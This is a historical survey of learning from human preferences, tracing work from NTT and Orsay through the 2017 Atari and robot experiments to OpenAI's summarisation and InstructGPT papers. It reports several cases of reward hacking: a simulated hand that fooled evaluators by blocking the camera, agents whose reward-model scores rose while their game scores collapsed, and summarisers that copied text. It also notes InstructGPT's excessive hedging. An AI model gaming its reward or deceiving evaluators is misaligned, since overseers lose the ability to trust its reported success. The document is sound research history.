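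In *Automatic Evaluation of Chat-oriented Dialogue Systems using Large-scale Multi-references*, Sugiyama, Meguro and Higashinaka (2017) at NTT predicted how people would rate a written reply by comparing it with many replies that people had already rated. The predictions had a correlation of 0.51 with human ratings for individual sentences. The method produced a learned score for free text, but it was meant to evaluate chatbots, not to train them.

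### Company research with some public money

Company research contributed more to these systems than to most of the robots in this history. Japan's education and science ministry partly funded the quiz agent through a grant for research on human-robot collaboration. The 2010 paper on the listening agent and the Japanese paper on ranked pairs list no outside funding, and all of their authors worked at NTT. Sugiyama submitted his thesis to the Nara Institute of Science and Technology, a national university.

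Layla El Asri and Romain Laroche worked for Orange in France. By 2016 El Asri also worked for Maluuba, a company in Montreal. Their co-authors Matthieu Geist, Bilal Piot and Olivier Pietquin held academic posts, several of them in units run jointly with the CNRS. The phone-booking system was part of the evaluation of an EU project called CLASSiC, which supplied the 740 calls. The paper on the 2017 experiment cites both the Japanese and the French work.

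### Geist, Piot and a game between policies

Three of the French researchers later worked on training language models. According to his Earth Species Project staff profile, *Olivier Pietquin*, Pietquin joined DeepMind in 2016 and was Google Brain's first hire in France. Geist was also an early member of Google Brain in France and later spent time at Cohere, a language-model company, according to the Earth Species Project's *Matthieu Geist*. Pietquin and Geist now work for the Earth Species Project, a non-profit that uses AI to study animal communication.

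*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023), which Geist and Piot co-wrote, proposed training language models with a preference relation, which compares answers in pairs, instead of a score for each answer. The aim is to find a policy whose answers people prefer at least half the time against those of any other policy. In game theory this is a Nash equilibrium, where no player can do better by changing strategy.

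An example based on theirs shows the difference. Suppose a model can give three answers, and people fall into three groups. Each group has one firm preference and otherwise chooses at random.

| Share of people | Firm preference |
|---|---|
| 32% | Answer 2 over answer 1 |
| 34% | Answer 1 over answer 3 |
| 34% | Answer 3 over answer 2 |

Overall, answer 2 beats answer 1, answer 1 beats answer 3, and answer 3 beats answer 2. A Bradley–Terry reward model gives answer 1 a very slightly higher score than the others, so a policy that maximises the score always gives answer 1. The Nash policy gives the three answers 34%, 34% and 32% of the time. If the first group grew to 36% and the others shrank to 32% each, the score-maximising policy would switch entirely to answer 2, while the Nash policy would hardly change.

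The mixture is more stable and leaves nobody out. But the policy has no information about who is asking, so it cannot give each person the answers they prefer.

Munos and colleagues discuss the 2011 papers from Orsay and from Darmstadt and Marburg as earlier work, along with the racing method. They also repeat the German group's point that a single numerical reward may be undesirable in medicine. Their discussion is direct evidence that language-model researchers had read the European work on preferences. They do not mention score-based inverse reinforcement learning in their account of earlier research, although two of them had helped develop it. Kaufmann and colleagues credit another 2023 paper, by Wang and colleagues, with first treating the problem as such a game.

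### Pietquin and the return to simpler training

Pietquin moved to Cohere at the end of 2023, according to The Org's directory entry *Olivier Pietquin*. There he worked on *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024), which questioned whether language models needed PPO, the usual reinforcement-learning algorithm. PPO treats every word fragment as a separate action and trains an extra network to estimate how well an unfinished answer is going. *Back to Basics* pointed out that the reward model scores only finished answers. It treated the whole answer as one action and went back to REINFORCE, a policy-gradient method from 1992.

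In their preferred version, the model writes several answers to the same prompt. Each answer's reward, including the KL penalty, is then compared with the average reward of the others:

advantage of answer i = reward of answer i − average reward of the other answers.

Suppose four answers receive rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 6. The last has an advantage of 6 − 2 = 4, because the other three average 2, so training makes it more likely. The third has an advantage of zero, because the other three also average 3. The first two have negative advantages, so training makes them less likely.

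A version of REINFORCE that still looked at partial answers beat PPO's win rate by 3.2% to 20.3%, depending on the model and the data. The version with several answers also did better than PPO and direct preference optimisation. REINFORCE has a reputation for erratic learning when there are many possible actions, but Ahmadian and colleagues attributed its success here to starting from a trained language model, which already concentrates its probability on a few sensible fragments. PPO's limit on each update took effect less than 5% of the time on average, and removing it made no meaningful difference.

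In earlier work with Orange, Pietquin had divided the score for a whole conversation into rewards for its individual moments, because a phone system had to learn from few calls. A language model starts with far more prior training and can learn from one score per answer.

Ratings also became usable again. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) lists Pietquin as a co-author of *Contrastive Policy Gradient*, a 2024 method for training language models on scores for whole answers. *Reverse Engineering Human Preferences with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used that method partly because it does not require comparisons, though the ratings in that study came from another language model.

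## The 2017 experiment that scaled the method up

In June 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind showed that paid contractors could teach a program to play Atari games by watching pairs of very short video clips and picking the better one. Their paper, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike et al., 2017), followed the approach the Orsay group had developed for small robots, but changed most of its parts so that it would work with large neural networks. Lambert treats the paper as the primary reference for early RLHF.

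The team wanted a method for tasks where people can recognise good behaviour but may not be able to demonstrate it. The method also had to work with non-expert teachers and take little of their time.

### Acting, asking and fitting at the same time

The agent, the program that learns to act, starts with a random policy. Three processes then run side by side.

1. The agent plays the game or controls a simulated robot. A standard reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts its policy to earn more of the reward that the reward model predicts.
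2. The system picks pairs of clips from the agent's behaviour and sends them to a person, who chooses the better clip, calls a tie or answers "can't tell".
3. The program adjusts the reward model so that it predicts the person's answers more accurately.

The 2017 agent kept practising with the current reward model while answers came in, whereas an Orsay robot waited for an answer after every run it showed. The reward therefore changed during training, and the team chose policy-gradient algorithms because they work well with a changing reward. Training included no penalty for moving away from the starting policy, which was random and not worth preserving.

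In the Atari games, people first compared 500 pairs of clips from the untrained agent. The rate of new comparisons then fell gradually, reaching about a tenth of its initial level after 45 million frames. The reward model learned from only the latest 3,000 comparisons, which gave more weight to judgements of the agent's newer behaviour.

The researchers also removed hints about the goal. In the standard simulations, a run ends when the robot falls over, so an agent can learn that falling is bad without any human feedback. They replaced these endings with a penalty that the agent had to learn about, and blacked out the score on the Atari screen.

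### From clips to rewards

The reward model gives a number to each moment of a clip, and the clip's score is the sum of these numbers. From the scores of two clips, the Bradley–Terry model predicts P(A preferred to B), the chance that the person prefers clip A. Training looks for the rewards that minimise

loss = −Σ [μ(A) ln P(A preferred to B) + μ(B) ln P(B preferred to A)],

where the sum covers all the recorded comparisons. If the person chose A, μ(A) is 1 and μ(B) is 0. In a tie, both are ½. The team discarded the "can't tell" answers, so it kept the German group's distinction between equal and incomparable outcomes when collecting data. The reward model still put every clip on a single scale.

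Suppose clip A shows the agent shooting an enemy ship, and the model scores clip A 2 points higher than clip B. The model then predicts an 88% chance that the person prefers A. The loss is 0.13 if the person does prefer A and 2.13 if they pick B, and the larger loss changes the model much more. Over thousands of comparisons, clips with exploding enemy ships win more often, so the model learns to give those moments a higher reward, even though nobody tells it which moments were good.

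The Bradley–Terry model assumes that mistakes become extremely rare when one clip is much better. However, the contractors could answer with the arrow keys, and anyone can press the wrong key even when the answer is obvious. The team therefore assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time. Half of those random answers will be right by luck, so

P(A preferred to B) = 0.9 × (the Bradley–Terry probability) + 0.05.

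| Gap between the clips' scores | Chance of a wrong answer, Bradley–Terry | Chance of a wrong answer, with the allowance | Loss from a wrong answer, Bradley–Terry | Loss from a wrong answer, with the allowance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 12% | 16% | 2.1 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 0.7% | 5.6% | 5.0 | 2.9 |
| 10 | 0.005% | 5.0% | 10.0 | 3.0 |

With the allowance, a single mistaken answer never adds more than about 3 to the loss, so it cannot distort the rewards very much. The Orsay group's error model, by contrast, assigned zero probability to a wrong answer when the gap was large.

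The system trained three reward models, each on its own random sample of the answers, and averaged their predictions after putting them on the same scale. To choose which pairs of clips to show people, it considered ten times as many as it needed and picked those on which the models' predictions varied most. If the models gave the first clip a 90%, 50% and 10% chance of winning, the system would probably show the pair to a person. If all three gave it 50%, the system would not, because the models all rated the clips about equally good.

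### What people taught the agents

| Task | Comparisons by people | Who judged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight simulated robot tasks | 700 each | Contractors, with one of the researchers judging two tasks | Close to training on the real reward |
| Seven Atari games | 5,500 each | Contractors | Mixed, with a clear success in Enduro and a failure in Qbert |
| Backflips by a one-legged robot | 900 | The researchers | Repeated backflips, landing upright |
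| Moving forward on one leg | 800 | The researchers | Learned |
| Driving level with other cars in Enduro | About 1,300 | The researchers | Level for much of the time, but confused by changes of scenery |

Contractors typically took three to five seconds to answer, and each task took between 30 minutes and five hours of their time. An Atari agent played for 50 million time steps, or more than 900 hours at normal speed. People saw clips covering about 0.5% of that play.

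On the robot tasks, people's answers ranged from half as useful to just as useful as those of a simulated teacher that always preferred the clip with the higher real reward. Agents trained with 1,400 simulated answers did slightly better than those trained on the real reward. The team suggested that the learned reward also gave credit for behaviour that usually leads to success, which makes learning easier.

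People did better than the simulated teacher on one task, which used a four-legged robot called Ant. Contractors were told to prefer clips in which the robot was standing upright, and this proved useful. The other instructions were just as specific. For the one-legged robot, contractors were to choose the clip in which it moved further to the right, and to use its height to break ties.

The contractors were therefore applying a written rule, and their personal tastes hardly mattered. This was a sensible way to test whether a program can recover a known goal from people's answers, but it provides little evidence of how well the method would learn what a particular person wants.

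The Atari results varied more. With 3,300 simulated answers, agents matched or nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning in BeamRider and Pong. In Space Invaders and Breakout they improved a lot but never matched it. Training on human answers usually worked about as well as training on simulated ones, or slightly worse. In Qbert, agents trained on human answers could not get past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing.

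Enduro is a racing game in which an agent that acts at random rarely overtakes another car, so it seldom earns the points it needs to learn from. People rewarded any progress towards overtaking, and the agent trained on their feedback beat the one trained on the score. But each result from human feedback comes from a single training run, whereas the other results are averages of three or five, so some of the differences may be luck.

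The backflip became the best-known result. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), teaching it took less than an hour of a person's time, while the robot gathered about 70 hours of simulated experience. The researchers also spent two hours writing a reward function by hand, which produced a working but less elegant backflip.

The researchers judged all three new behaviours, including the backflip, themselves. The evidence that non-experts can teach a system comes from tasks that already had a score. *Learning through human feedback*, DeepMind's announcement of the work (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017), nevertheless gave backflips as an example of what a system could learn from a non-expert.

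### What happened without each part

Christiano and colleagues also used simulated teachers to test the system with parts removed one at a time. The most important result came when they collected all the feedback at the start of training. The agents then learned to maximise a reward model that captured only part of the goal. In Pong, some learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and repeated the same rally endlessly.

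The reward model had learned from the clumsy play of an untrained agent. As the agent improved, it reached situations that nobody had judged, and the model's predicted rewards for them could be much too high. With feedback throughout training, people can see behaviour that the model overrates and mark it down. The Darmstadt robot-hand system had dealt with a similar problem by requesting new ratings for unfamiliar grasps.

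Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) gave an even clearer example in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, which covered nine games. They froze a fully trained reward model and used it to train a new agent from scratch. The agent's score according to the reward model kept rising while its real score in the game collapsed. Even a reward model that had learned from feedback throughout one agent's training could be exploited by a second agent trained on it.

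Other changes mattered less consistently:

- **Single frames instead of clips.** On the robot tasks, the system would have needed many more comparisons to do as well. Longer clips were more useful per comparison but less useful per second of video. The team chose the shortest length at which people were no longer spending most of their time working out what was going on.
- **Scores instead of comparisons.** Comparisons worked much better on the robot tasks, where the size of the rewards varied widely. In the Atari games, neither was consistently better. The researchers had chosen comparisons mainly because people found it easier to be consistent with them.
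- **Random questions.** Choosing questions by disagreement made performance worse on some tasks.

Disagreement is still an unreliable guide to which questions to ask. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) tested it on 12 simulated tasks, and the paper's main method looked worse overall than a version with randomly chosen questions, largely because of the results on two tasks.

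These tests also used a teacher who never made mistakes. In *B-Pref*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) rebuilt the 2017 method with a newer learning algorithm and tested it with simulated teachers that had various human weaknesses. The method performed well when teachers skipped questions or declared ties, but often performed badly when they gave wrong answers.

### Which debts the researchers acknowledged

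Christiano and colleagues list ten earlier works on reinforcement learning from human ratings or rankings. Seven come from groups covered in earlier sections: three from Darmstadt, two from Orsay, one from the French dialogue researchers and one from NTT. The other three are North American. Christiano and colleagues separately cite the German framework of 2012 and several projects in interactive evolution, including a website where people bred pictures together.

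Being on such a list shows only that the team knew of the work. Three statements about what the method resembles are stronger evidence. According to these, its basic approach is the same as in the Orsay papers from 2012 and 2014, it uses uncertainty to choose questions in a similar way to Daniel and colleagues' grasping robot, and its way of asking people closely follows a method from Oregon State University. Pietquin and Piot, who had worked on learning rewards from scored dialogues, also read drafts of the paper.

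Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli introduced the Oregon method in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, published in 2012 with US Navy research funding. They thought the 2011 Orsay method was too demanding for experts, who had to judge runs long enough to represent a whole policy. Their program showed the expert two runs from the same starting point, usually only 10 or 20 steps long, and the expert chose the one closer to the behaviour they had in mind.

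The program kept a range of policies that fitted the answers so far. To find a question, it drew two of these policies at random and ran both from the same situation. If the runs differed enough, it showed them to the expert. A slower version compared many possible questions and picked the one whose answer would change its estimates most.

When the task was to drive a car out of a valley, 50 questions chosen by the slower version worked as well as more than 500 chosen at random. On two other tasks, choosing questions carefully made little difference. A program played the expert throughout, so the study did not show whether people could answer such questions, but the 2017 experiment showed that they could.

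The 2017 team also dropped the requirement that both clips in a pair start from the same situation. Wilson and colleagues could place their simulated car anywhere, but an Atari agent may take a long time to reach an advanced level, so the clips usually began in different situations. The Darmstadt survey of the same year described no method that could handle this. To keep the answers comparable, the team instructed contractors to ignore how the agent had got into its situation and judge only what happened in the clip.

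Another North American project, which the researchers cite separately from the list, had learned a model of a person's feedback years before. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, introduced TAMER at the University of Texas, with funding from two US government agencies. A trainer watched the agent and pressed one key for approval and another for disapproval. The program learned to predict this feedback and always chose the action with the highest prediction. If the trainer pressed nothing, it left the model unchanged, because the person might have stopped paying attention. (The Plymouth robot later counted silence as approval.)

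Nine people taught TAMER to play Tetris, and by the third game it was clearing about 66 lines per game. Programs that learned without a person took hundreds of games to get started, although the best eventually cleared hundreds of thousands of lines.

This pattern follows from what TAMER predicts. Knox and Stone assumed that a trainer who praises a move has already considered its consequences, so TAMER chose moves based only on the immediate approval it predicted. That makes learning fast, but the agent depends on the trainer's understanding of the game. The 2017 agent added up predicted rewards over time and had to learn which moves led to them. It needed far more practice, but its teachers only had to recognise a good result. Lambert names TAMER among the first approaches similar to modern RLHF, and Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that it also learned a reward function, though for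 much simpler tasks.

Pilarski, Dawson and colleagues used occasional human feedback to train a simulated artificial arm in *Online Human Training of a Myoelectric Prosthesis Controller via Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning*, another of the three North American works on the list. The arm learned only while a person was giving feedback. That suits someone adjusting their own prosthesis, but nobody could supervise an Atari agent for hundreds of hours.

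### What changed from the Orsay method

| | Orsay robots | 2017 experiment |
|---|---|---|
| What people compared | Whole runs | Clips of one to two seconds |
| Form of the reward | Weighted sum of features | Neural network |
| Teachers | Usually one person or program per robot | Several contractors, who could share a training run |
| Number of comparisons | Usually a few dozen at most | Hundreds or thousands |
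| Source of the questions | The robot looked for a new run worth showing | Clips of what the agent had already done |
| Choice of question | Expected utility of selection | Disagreement between three reward models |

Christiano and colleagues gave reasons for most of these changes. Their Atari agents learned from the screen image, without hand-designed features, so they could not use a weighted sum of features. They used short clips because these were quick to judge. The experiment needed about a hundred times as many comparisons as the Orsay work, but the team estimated that it took less than ten times as much human time.

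They were less satisfied with how the system chose its questions. They called choosing by disagreement a crude approximation and wrote that a question should ideally be chosen for the expected value of its answer, as in the Orsay work, but they left that for later.

In his 2024 talk, Akrour listed three "main concessions" that had made the method work with deep networks. First, the agent acts to earn reward and no longer to learn what the teacher wants, and the system picks its questions from recordings that may all look much alike. Second, three neural networks may estimate the uncertainty of the reward poorly. Third, choosing questions by how much the networks disagree may waste some on behaviour that no good policy would produce, a problem that the Orsay criterion avoided.

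In his first two points, Akrour asked whether the shortcut was good enough, and the 2017 results suggest that it often was. His third point has more support, because choosing by disagreement gave mixed results.

He also objected to the use of several teachers, which he said defeated the purpose of personalisation. The team had spread the comparisons across contractors, probably because there were too many for one person. His objection matters much more for a farmer who wants advice suited to their own priorities than for Pong, where everybody agrees on what winning means. Even there, Christiano and colleagues suspected that inconsistency between contractors had made the human answers less useful.

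The researchers disagreed about how much the number of comparisons mattered. The paper puts the cost of training one Atari agent at about $25 for computing and $36 for five hours of labelling at the US minimum wage, and concludes that reducing the feedback further would gain little. DeepMind's announcement, by three of the same researchers, states that the number of comparisons would have to fall before the method could solve real-world problems. These claims can both be right, because a laboratory can easily pay for five hours of labelling, but few people would spend five hours teaching a household robot one task.

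The number of comparisons has since fallen in some settings. In *OPRIDE*, an Atari study from 2026, each evaluator made 50 comparisons per task. However, the agents learned from existing recordings, so they did not have to discover how to play from scratch.

### From teaching robots to aligning AI

Earlier groups had practical reasons for learning from people's judgements, such as the difficulty of writing a reward for a swarm.

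Christiano and colleagues also wrote in their introduction that a system given a simple reward function may satisfy the function without satisfying people. They connected this to longer-term concerns that AI systems might pursue goals that conflict with human values, citing, among other works, *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book on the dangers of machines far more capable than people. OpenAI's announcement began by presenting the removal of handwritten goals as a step towards safe AI.

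The technical problem was the same as with the robot vacuum cleaner that covers up dirt. But the researchers now expected such systems to become more capable, so they thought a badly chosen goal could do more harm.

Learning from people did not remove the problem. OpenAI described a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object but instead moved between the object and the camera. This looked like a grasp, so the evaluators approved. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines that made depth easier to judge. Unlike with the endless Pong rally, more feedback would not have helped while the evaluators were still being fooled.

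Leike, Krueger and colleagues turned the approach into a research programme in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018). They called the task of making agents act as a user intends the "agent alignment problem", and proposed to solve it by learning a reward model from the user and training an agent to maximise it. They cited the Orsay and German work, the French dialogue research and TAMER as examples of different ways for a user to communicate intentions.

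The programme assumes that a model can learn people's intentions accurately enough, and that for many tasks it is easier to judge a result than to produce it. The second assumption was also the Orsay group's reason for using comparisons. Leike and colleagues relied on it much more, because they wanted to train agents that would outperform people at a wide range of tasks.

At that level, people may no longer be able to judge the results unaided. Leike and colleagues proposed recursive reward modelling, in which people first train agents on simpler tasks and then use them as assistants when judging a more capable agent. To train an agent to write a fantasy novel, for example, a user might rely on other agents to summarise the plot, check the grammar and track character development. These tasks are easier than writing the novel, so the user can train the assistants in the ordinary way. The researchers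 did not know whether the assistants' mistakes would build up from one stage to the next.

They thought reward hacking might be the approach's greatest weakness, and used the collapsing Atari score as their example. One of their remedies was continued feedback, but it comes only after the agent has done something wrong. They suggested blocking actions that should never happen instead of penalizing them, because an agent can make up for a large penalty by earning more reward elsewhere.

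Leike and colleagues considered only a single agent with a single user. They left out the question of whose preferences an agent should follow, though they called it obviously important. In the Atari experiments of the year before, several contractors had sometimes trained the same agent.

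## From robot behaviour to written answers, 2019 to 2022

Between 2019 and 2022, researchers at OpenAI applied learning from comparisons to text instead of games and simulated robots. Paul Christiano, first author on the 2017 paper, also co-wrote the three main papers. Ziegler and colleagues (2019) trained the language model GPT-2 to continue stories in a chosen style and to write summaries. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) worked only on summaries and fixed several problems from the 2019 study. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained GPT-3 to follow a wide range of written instructions and called the result InstructGPT.

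Ziegler and colleagues had two reasons for moving to language. People often express complicated values in words, which simulated robots and games don't use. Proposals for supervising more capable AI, such as recursive reward modelling, also require machines that can communicate with the people judging them.

### One method on three tasks

Each team collected judgements of texts and trained a reward model to predict those judgements. The team then used PPO to train the language model to write texts with higher predicted reward, with a KL penalty to keep the model close to a reference policy.

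| | Ziegler and colleagues, 2019 | Stiennon and colleagues, 2020 | Ouyang and colleagues, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Continue stories cheerfully or vividly; summarise Reddit posts and news articles | Summarise Reddit posts in fewer than 48 word fragments | Follow instructions, most of them from OpenAI's customers |
| Largest model trained this way | 774 million parameters | 6.7 billion | 175 billion |
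| Judgements | 5,000 for each style and 60,000 for each kind of summary, each picking the best of four texts | 64,832 choices between two summaries | Rankings of four to nine answers to each of 33,000 prompts |
| Labellers | Freelancers whom the company Scale AI supplied and filtered | At least 36 contractors, whom OpenAI trained | About 40 contractors who had passed a screening test |
| Agreement between labellers | 38% on cheerfulness, 46% on Reddit summaries | 72% | 73% |
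| Main result | Labellers preferred the new stories to the original model's at least 86% of the time, but the summarisers mostly copied | A model with 1.3 billion parameters beat human-written summaries 61% of the time | Labellers preferred the largest model's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time |

The agreement rates are not directly comparable, because two people choosing at random would agree 25% of the time with four texts and 50% with two. Even so, the 2019 labellers agreed much less often than the researchers, who picked the same text about 60% of the time.

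Ziegler and colleagues offered four texts at once so that a labeller had to read the prompt only once. With more than two options, the Bradley–Terry formula becomes

P(text i is chosen) = exp(rᵢ) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂) + exp(r₃) + exp(r₄)).

If the reward model gives four summaries scores of 2, 1, 1 and 0, it predicts that a labeller will choose them 53%, 20%, 20% and 7% of the time.

The 33,000 rankings from 2022 gave between about 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs of answers, minus any ties, because a ranking of four answers contains six pairs and a ranking of nine contains 36. Pairs from the same ranking are closely related, as were the pairs NTT derived from its ratings of conversations. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs together as separate examples, the reward model overfitted and predicted new judgements less well, so they processed all the pairs from each prompt together.

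### Summarisers that learned to copy

The 2019 summarisation models copied whole sentences from Reddit posts 71% of the time and from news articles 98% of the time, although nobody had designed them to do this.

The instructions told labellers to reject summaries that contained information missing from the original, but did not mention copying. GPT-2 already copied sentences sometimes, and a copied sentence is usually true. Labellers therefore tended to choose summaries with copied sentences, the reward model learned to score them highly, and training made copying more common. Some labellers may also have used copying as a shortcut for judging accuracy, because checking that a sentence appears in the article is much quicker than checking that a paraphrase is accurate.

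Copying made the summaries more truthful. The researchers checked 30 summaries of Reddit posts and 30 of news articles, and found 26 and 29 of them accurate. For a model trained to imitate human-written summaries, the figures were only 8 and 19, often because it mixed up names. Labellers preferred the copied summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time for Reddit posts and 84% for news. But they liked the results of a simple rule, copying the first three sentences, even better.

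OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) acknowledged that the models had matched the labellers' preferences, which "did not always match our own". The summariser gave its labellers what they were choosing, so its failure differed from that of the simulated robot hand, which misled its evaluators by only seeming to grasp an object. This mismatch between the labellers and the researchers who had hired them could not have arisen when a researcher taught a robot personally.

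In 2020, OpenAI's newly trained labellers still rated the first three sentences of a news article above the human-written summary, by 6.23 to 5.54 out of 7. Their preference was partly justified. Stiennon and colleagues looked at 20 cases with a large gap in ratings and found that the human summary left out a key point in 13, often because its writer assumed that readers had seen the headline. Ten of the human summaries contained information that was not in the article.

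For Reddit posts, labellers in 2019 preferred copied opening sentences to human-written summaries 97% of the time, but simple copying did poorly in 2020. Better training of labellers is a likely reason, although the 2020 team had also removed many poor human summaries from the data.

### Teaching the labellers

Ziegler and colleagues blamed their results mainly on the quality of the judgements. Their system needed new judgements throughout training, and by the time Scale AI identified a careless labeller, the reward model might already have learned from that person's work. Stiennon and colleagues instead collected judgements in large batches, which left time to check them.

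The researchers also spent much more effort on the labellers. They compared many summaries themselves before writing the instructions. New labellers received paid training, during which they sometimes saw which summary the researchers had chosen and why. OpenAI kept those who worked fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough. It answered labellers' questions in a shared chat room and dismissed the weakest performers. Labellers wrote down what they understood from each summary before reading the post, which exposed ambiguities they would have missed if they had read the post first.

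On one set of comparisons, labellers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, and researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. Much of the disagreement therefore came from the difficulty of the task. When researchers discussed their comparisons, their agreement rose to about 95%, so many of their disagreements did not reflect firm differences in taste. Most comparisons went to a single labeller. Taking the majority view of three would have raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%, but the team preferred to cover more summaries.

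People preferred summaries from a model trained on feedback to those from a model ten times its size that had only been trained to imitate human-written summaries. Part of the advantage came from writing longer summaries, but after adjusting for length, people still preferred the largest feedback-trained model's summaries to the human-written ones about 65% of the time. The reward model was more biased towards longer summaries than people were. When labellers had improved a summary by shortening it, other people preferred the new version 76% of the time, while the reward model scored it higher only 63% of the time.

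As with the Atari agents, too much training on a fixed reward model made the results worse. When the KL penalty was weak enough, the predicted scores kept rising while people liked the summaries less, until the predictions were negatively correlated with people's preferences.

### From summaries to instructions

InstructGPT had to handle varied requests, such as writing a story, explaining code and suggesting career ideas. Some requests involved sensitive subjects, so Ouyang and colleagues screened applicants on how well they recognised such content, how closely their rankings matched the researchers' and how carefully they answered delicate prompts. Because the law did not allow them to hire by demographic group, they also asked applicants for which topics and cultural groups they felt able to judge sensitive content.

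Training had three stages. GPT-3 first learned to imitate about 13,000 example answers, most of them to prompts that labellers had written. A reward model then learned from the rankings, and finally PPO trained the language model on the reward model's scores. Labellers preferred the answers of the smallest InstructGPT, with 1.3 billion parameters, to those of the original GPT-3, with 175 billion. In tasks where an answer should use only the supplied text, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Tests for social bias showed no improvement.

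InstructGPT also hedged too much. When asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that nobody could accurately predict the outcome. The researchers suspected that this was because they had told labellers to reward humility about what one knows.

Contractors who had produced no training data liked InstructGPT's answers about as much as those who had. This shows the model had learned more than the quirks of a few dozen people. But the new contractors came from the same suppliers, so the result is weak evidence of what the wider public would prefer.

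### One prompt, one answer

A robot faces a series of situations, each affected by its earlier actions, and collects rewards along the way. InstructGPT receives a prompt x, writes an answer y and gets a single reward for the finished text, r(x, y) minus the KL penalty, and the episode ends. Ouyang and colleagues call this a bandit environment. The name comes from the one-armed bandit, a slot machine on which each pull of the lever is a separate game.

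The model still writes one word fragment at a time, so the probability of an answer is a product:

π(y|x) = π(y₁|x) × π(y₂|x, y₁) × π(y₃|x, y₁, y₂) × …

When a language model writes an answer, the next situation is just the text so far with one more fragment added. Its developers don't have to predict physical events such as a wheel slipping or a person stepping back, so they need neither a simulator nor a model of how the world responds.

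Robot researchers found it difficult to return to the same situation to compare actions. This difficulty doesn't arise with a language model, which can answer the same prompt any number of times.

The move from robot behaviour to written answers also removes information. The ATR robot's reward came from what a person did after the robot acted. If a woman asks a language model about a contract and then signs it, the episode does not include any regret she later feels.

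The method also depends on starting with a capable model. Labellers can choose between GPT-3's answers because they are already readable, whereas an untrained network would produce random text that nobody could sensibly rank. The final training stage for the largest InstructGPT took less than 2% of the computing used to train GPT-3.

### Seven assumptions that changed

The 2017 experiment falls between the two columns of this table. It used several contractors and thousands of comparisons, but the system it trained still controlled a simulated body or played a game.

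| | Robot era | Text era |
|---|---|---|
| Who judges | Usually one person, often a researcher, or a program | Dozens of paid labellers |
| Whose preferences count | The teacher's | The researchers', through their instructions, along with the labellers' and customers' |
| How many judgements | Usually a few dozen at most | Thousands to hundreds of thousands |
| What exploration costs | Time, battery charge and wear | Computing |
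| What a mistake costs | One failed attempt, or occasionally a damaged robot | Little during training, but the same error may reach many users later |
| Whether the judge sees the whole behaviour | Usually, by watching a complete run | The whole answer, but not how anyone uses it |
| What success means | The robot does the task | People prefer the answers |

Labelling became a job, and at least six of the contractors OpenAI thanked in 2020 appear again in the 2022 acknowledgements. Experience makes labellers more consistent but less like ordinary users.

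Someone teaching a robot to keep a comfortable distance knows what feels comfortable, whereas a labeller has to guess what a stranger wanted from a prompt. Stiennon and colleagues said they wanted summaries that were good by their own judgement, and had hired labellers because they could not do all the comparisons themselves. Ouyang and colleagues added that customers influenced InstructGPT by supplying the prompts, and that the customer waiting list had begun with OpenAI employees. Of the 19 labellers who answered a survey, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American.

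When labellers disagree, training favours the more common view. Ouyang and colleagues doubted that this was always right, for example when a text mainly affects a minority group.

The number of human judgements needed depends on the task. For writing in a cheerful or vivid style, 5,000 worked about as well as 20,000. For summaries, doubling the number of comparisons made the reward model only about 1.1 percentage points more accurate, while doubling the model's size added 1.8 points. The German chess program had used more comparisons than most of these systems, but it took them from existing annotations.

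Stiennon and colleagues' models each wrote a million summaries during reinforcement learning. If a robot needed ten seconds for each attempt, a million attempts would take almost four months without a break. Generating text is faster, but training the larger summariser still took about 320 days of graphics-processor time, spread over many machines.

**Undetected training errors.** The robot hand that broke its thumb had to find another grip, but a bad answer in training does no physical damage, so serious errors can be easy to overlook. One night in 2019, a programming error reversed the sign of the reward while the text stayed fluent. Labellers had instructions to mark sexually explicit stories very low, so the model soon wrote nothing else. The researchers were asleep and found out only when training had finished. They suggested letting every labeller stop the process, as workers on a Toyota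 production line can.

Once a language model is released, the same error can occur on many machines. Ouyang and colleagues advised using such models only with great care in areas such as medical diagnosis and credit decisions.

A labeller can read a complete answer, which is an improvement on 2017, when people saw clips of one or two seconds. But reading an answer does not show whether it is true. OpenAI generally told labellers to skip prompts that required expertise they lacked. Labellers also could not see where a customer would use the text, though an advertisement and a school essay may need different answers to the same request.

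Success at balancing a pole can be measured without asking for anyone's opinion, but the text papers measured success mainly by how often labellers preferred one model's answers to another's. Ziegler and colleagues called it perilous to use the same pool of people for training and evaluation, because a good result may show only that the model has learned to please them. Ouyang and colleagues had labellers put helpfulness first when producing the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations.

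### From teaching a machine to aligning a model

The Orsay researchers wanted people with no technical training to be able to program a robot. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues still listed teaching by non-experts among their four aims. By 2022, hired workers compared InstructGPT's outputs, and users expressed their wishes by writing prompts. A prompt applied only to a single request, and users could not teach the model a lasting preference by choosing between answers.

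The stated goal was now for a general model to act as its users intend and to be helpful, honest and harmless. *Lecture 8*, from the course that accompanies Lambert's book, links the central role of preferences in RLHF to the alignment community's interest in goals as complicated as "human values". Ouyang and colleagues, however, wrote that they had aligned InstructGPT with the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their labellers and themselves, and not with human values in general.

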